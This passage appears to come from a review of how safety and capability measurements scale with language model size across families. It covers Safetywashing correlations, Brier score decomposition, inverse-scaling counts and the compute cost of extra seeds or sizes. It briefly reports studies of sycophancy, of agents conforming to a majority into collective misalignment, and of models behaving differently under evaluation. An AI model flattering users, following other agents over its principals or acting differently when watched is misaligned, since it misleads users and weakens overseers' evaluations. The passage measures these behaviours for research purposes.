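Choshen and colleagues also asked whether one family's scaling law could help predict another's. The fitted laws often differed greatly, including in how fast loss fell with size. Borrowing the effect of size from another family and adding results from a single model sometimes worked well, but its accuracy varied between families. In OLMo, checkpoints of 1B models predicted the 7B model's loss to within 1%. In OPT, predictions for the 175B model were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when they started from models of about 9B, 13B and 30B.

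### Which safety scores track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They used a dozen ordinary benchmarks to compute a general ability score for each of 27 base models and 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety score. A positive number below means that more capable models score as safer. The two calibration rows use MMLU accuracy instead of the general ability score.

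| Safety measure | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Calibration, by average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with model ability, but scores on most of the bias tests did not. Three bias tests had correlations between −0.37 and 0.33 in chat models, which fits the finding that most families showed no consistent trend with size. Winogender, another bias test, had a correlation of 0.76, probably because it tests whether the model understands the sentence.

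The TruthfulQA result is the opposite of the declines of 2021. Both can be true because ability is not the same as size, and a newer model can be more capable than a much larger, older one. The sycophancy result matches Anthropic's and PaLM's trends. But Ren and colleagues also pooled models from many families, so neither correlation shows what happens within a family.

Pooling families might also explain the calibration rows. Calibration error fell with size within several families but had almost no correlation with accuracy across base models. If some families start out better calibrated than others, as GPT-2 did compared with LLaMA, those differences could hide the trend. The results also came from different tests, so this is a guess.

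The Brier score gives such a different answer because it combines two things:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement term

The refinement term is the average of a × (1 − a), where a is the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence. It shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. Ren and colleagues recommend using calibration error when comparing models.

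### What papers in 2026 ask for

Many recent papers check whether a size trend recurs in several families, though their standards vary. Saxena and colleagues highlighted the 13 subtasks that showed inverse scaling in at least three of their four vision-language families. They called this cutoff a reporting choice and tested it by changing other parts of the analysis. Eleven subtasks remained when they required the larger model to be at least twice the size of the smaller one, and eight remained when they excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

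The study's counts allow a rough check against chance. It compared 222 subtasks in each family and found inverse scaling in 171 of the 888 combinations of family and subtask, or about 19%. Inverse scaling appeared in exactly two families for 29 subtasks, no more than the 32 or so expected if the 171 cases had fallen at random. It appeared in three or more families for 13 subtasks, over twice the 5 or so expected. Even that excess may not reflect a shared weakness, because the smaller model needed a lead of only five questions, which is easier to reach by chance on a subtask with many questions.

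*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) chose its models by a fixed rule, so the researchers could not pick families after seeing the results. The rule was to use the latest suitable model from each of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers then added two more sizes each from Qwen and Gemma. The added Qwen models are from an older generation than the 27B one chosen under the rule, so they differ from it in more than size.

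Other papers test only two sizes per family. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the larger model followed the majority more strongly in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 2.5, but the effect was pronounced only in Qwen 2.5. If size had no effect, three independent families would still all show the same direction one time in four. The models' built-in preference for one opinion fell with size in Qwen 2.5 and rose slightly in the other two families. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covered several families but had two sizes only for Llama 3.1, and described that comparison as observational, not causal.

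A trend can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) tested for a trend with size separately in OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3, and corrected for the number of tests. Almost every test on base models was significant, but the gap between the models and human writers barely changed with size.

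### What another family, seed or size would cost

The training times in *LLaMA* give a rough idea of how much computing more evidence would require. Each figure is the number of GPU-hours for one successful run.

| Addition | Training cost (processor-hours) | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A family that is already public | None | Whether the trend appears with other data and another recipe |
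| Second seed at 7B | 82,432 | How much scores vary between runs at that size |
| Second seed at 65B | 1,022,362 | Whether the largest model's score was unusual |
| New size near 33B | 530,432 | Whether the change between neighbouring sizes is gradual |
| New four-size family with different data | 1,770,394 | Whether the data changes the trend |

Adding a public family takes by far the least work, because researchers only have to run the test. They may not need many models, since Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same predictions as all 47. But finding out why a public family disagrees requires the experiment in the table's last row, which takes as much work as the original sweep.

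Repeating training runs with different seeds is practical at small sizes. One 65B run takes as much compute as twelve 7B runs, though noise at 7B is only a guide to noise at 65B. Adding a new model size mainly helps show the shape of a trend. A 45B model in the Gopher family would reduce the standard error of the family's slope by only about a tenth, but it could show whether the 20.8-point rise on TruthfulQA between 7.1B and 280B was sudden.

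For a claim about language models in general, the spread between families sets a limit on what seeds can do. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true slopes across families and s the standard error of the slope measured in one. With F independent families, the average slope has a standard error of

√[ (τ² + s²) / F ]

If τ is 2 points per tenfold increase in model size and s is 1.5, one family gives a standard error of 2.5. Training ten seeds at every size would reduce it only to 2.1, while adding a second family would reduce it to 1.8. But a laboratory that wants to forecast its own next model, with the same data and recipe, can ignore τ and should spend the money on seeds.
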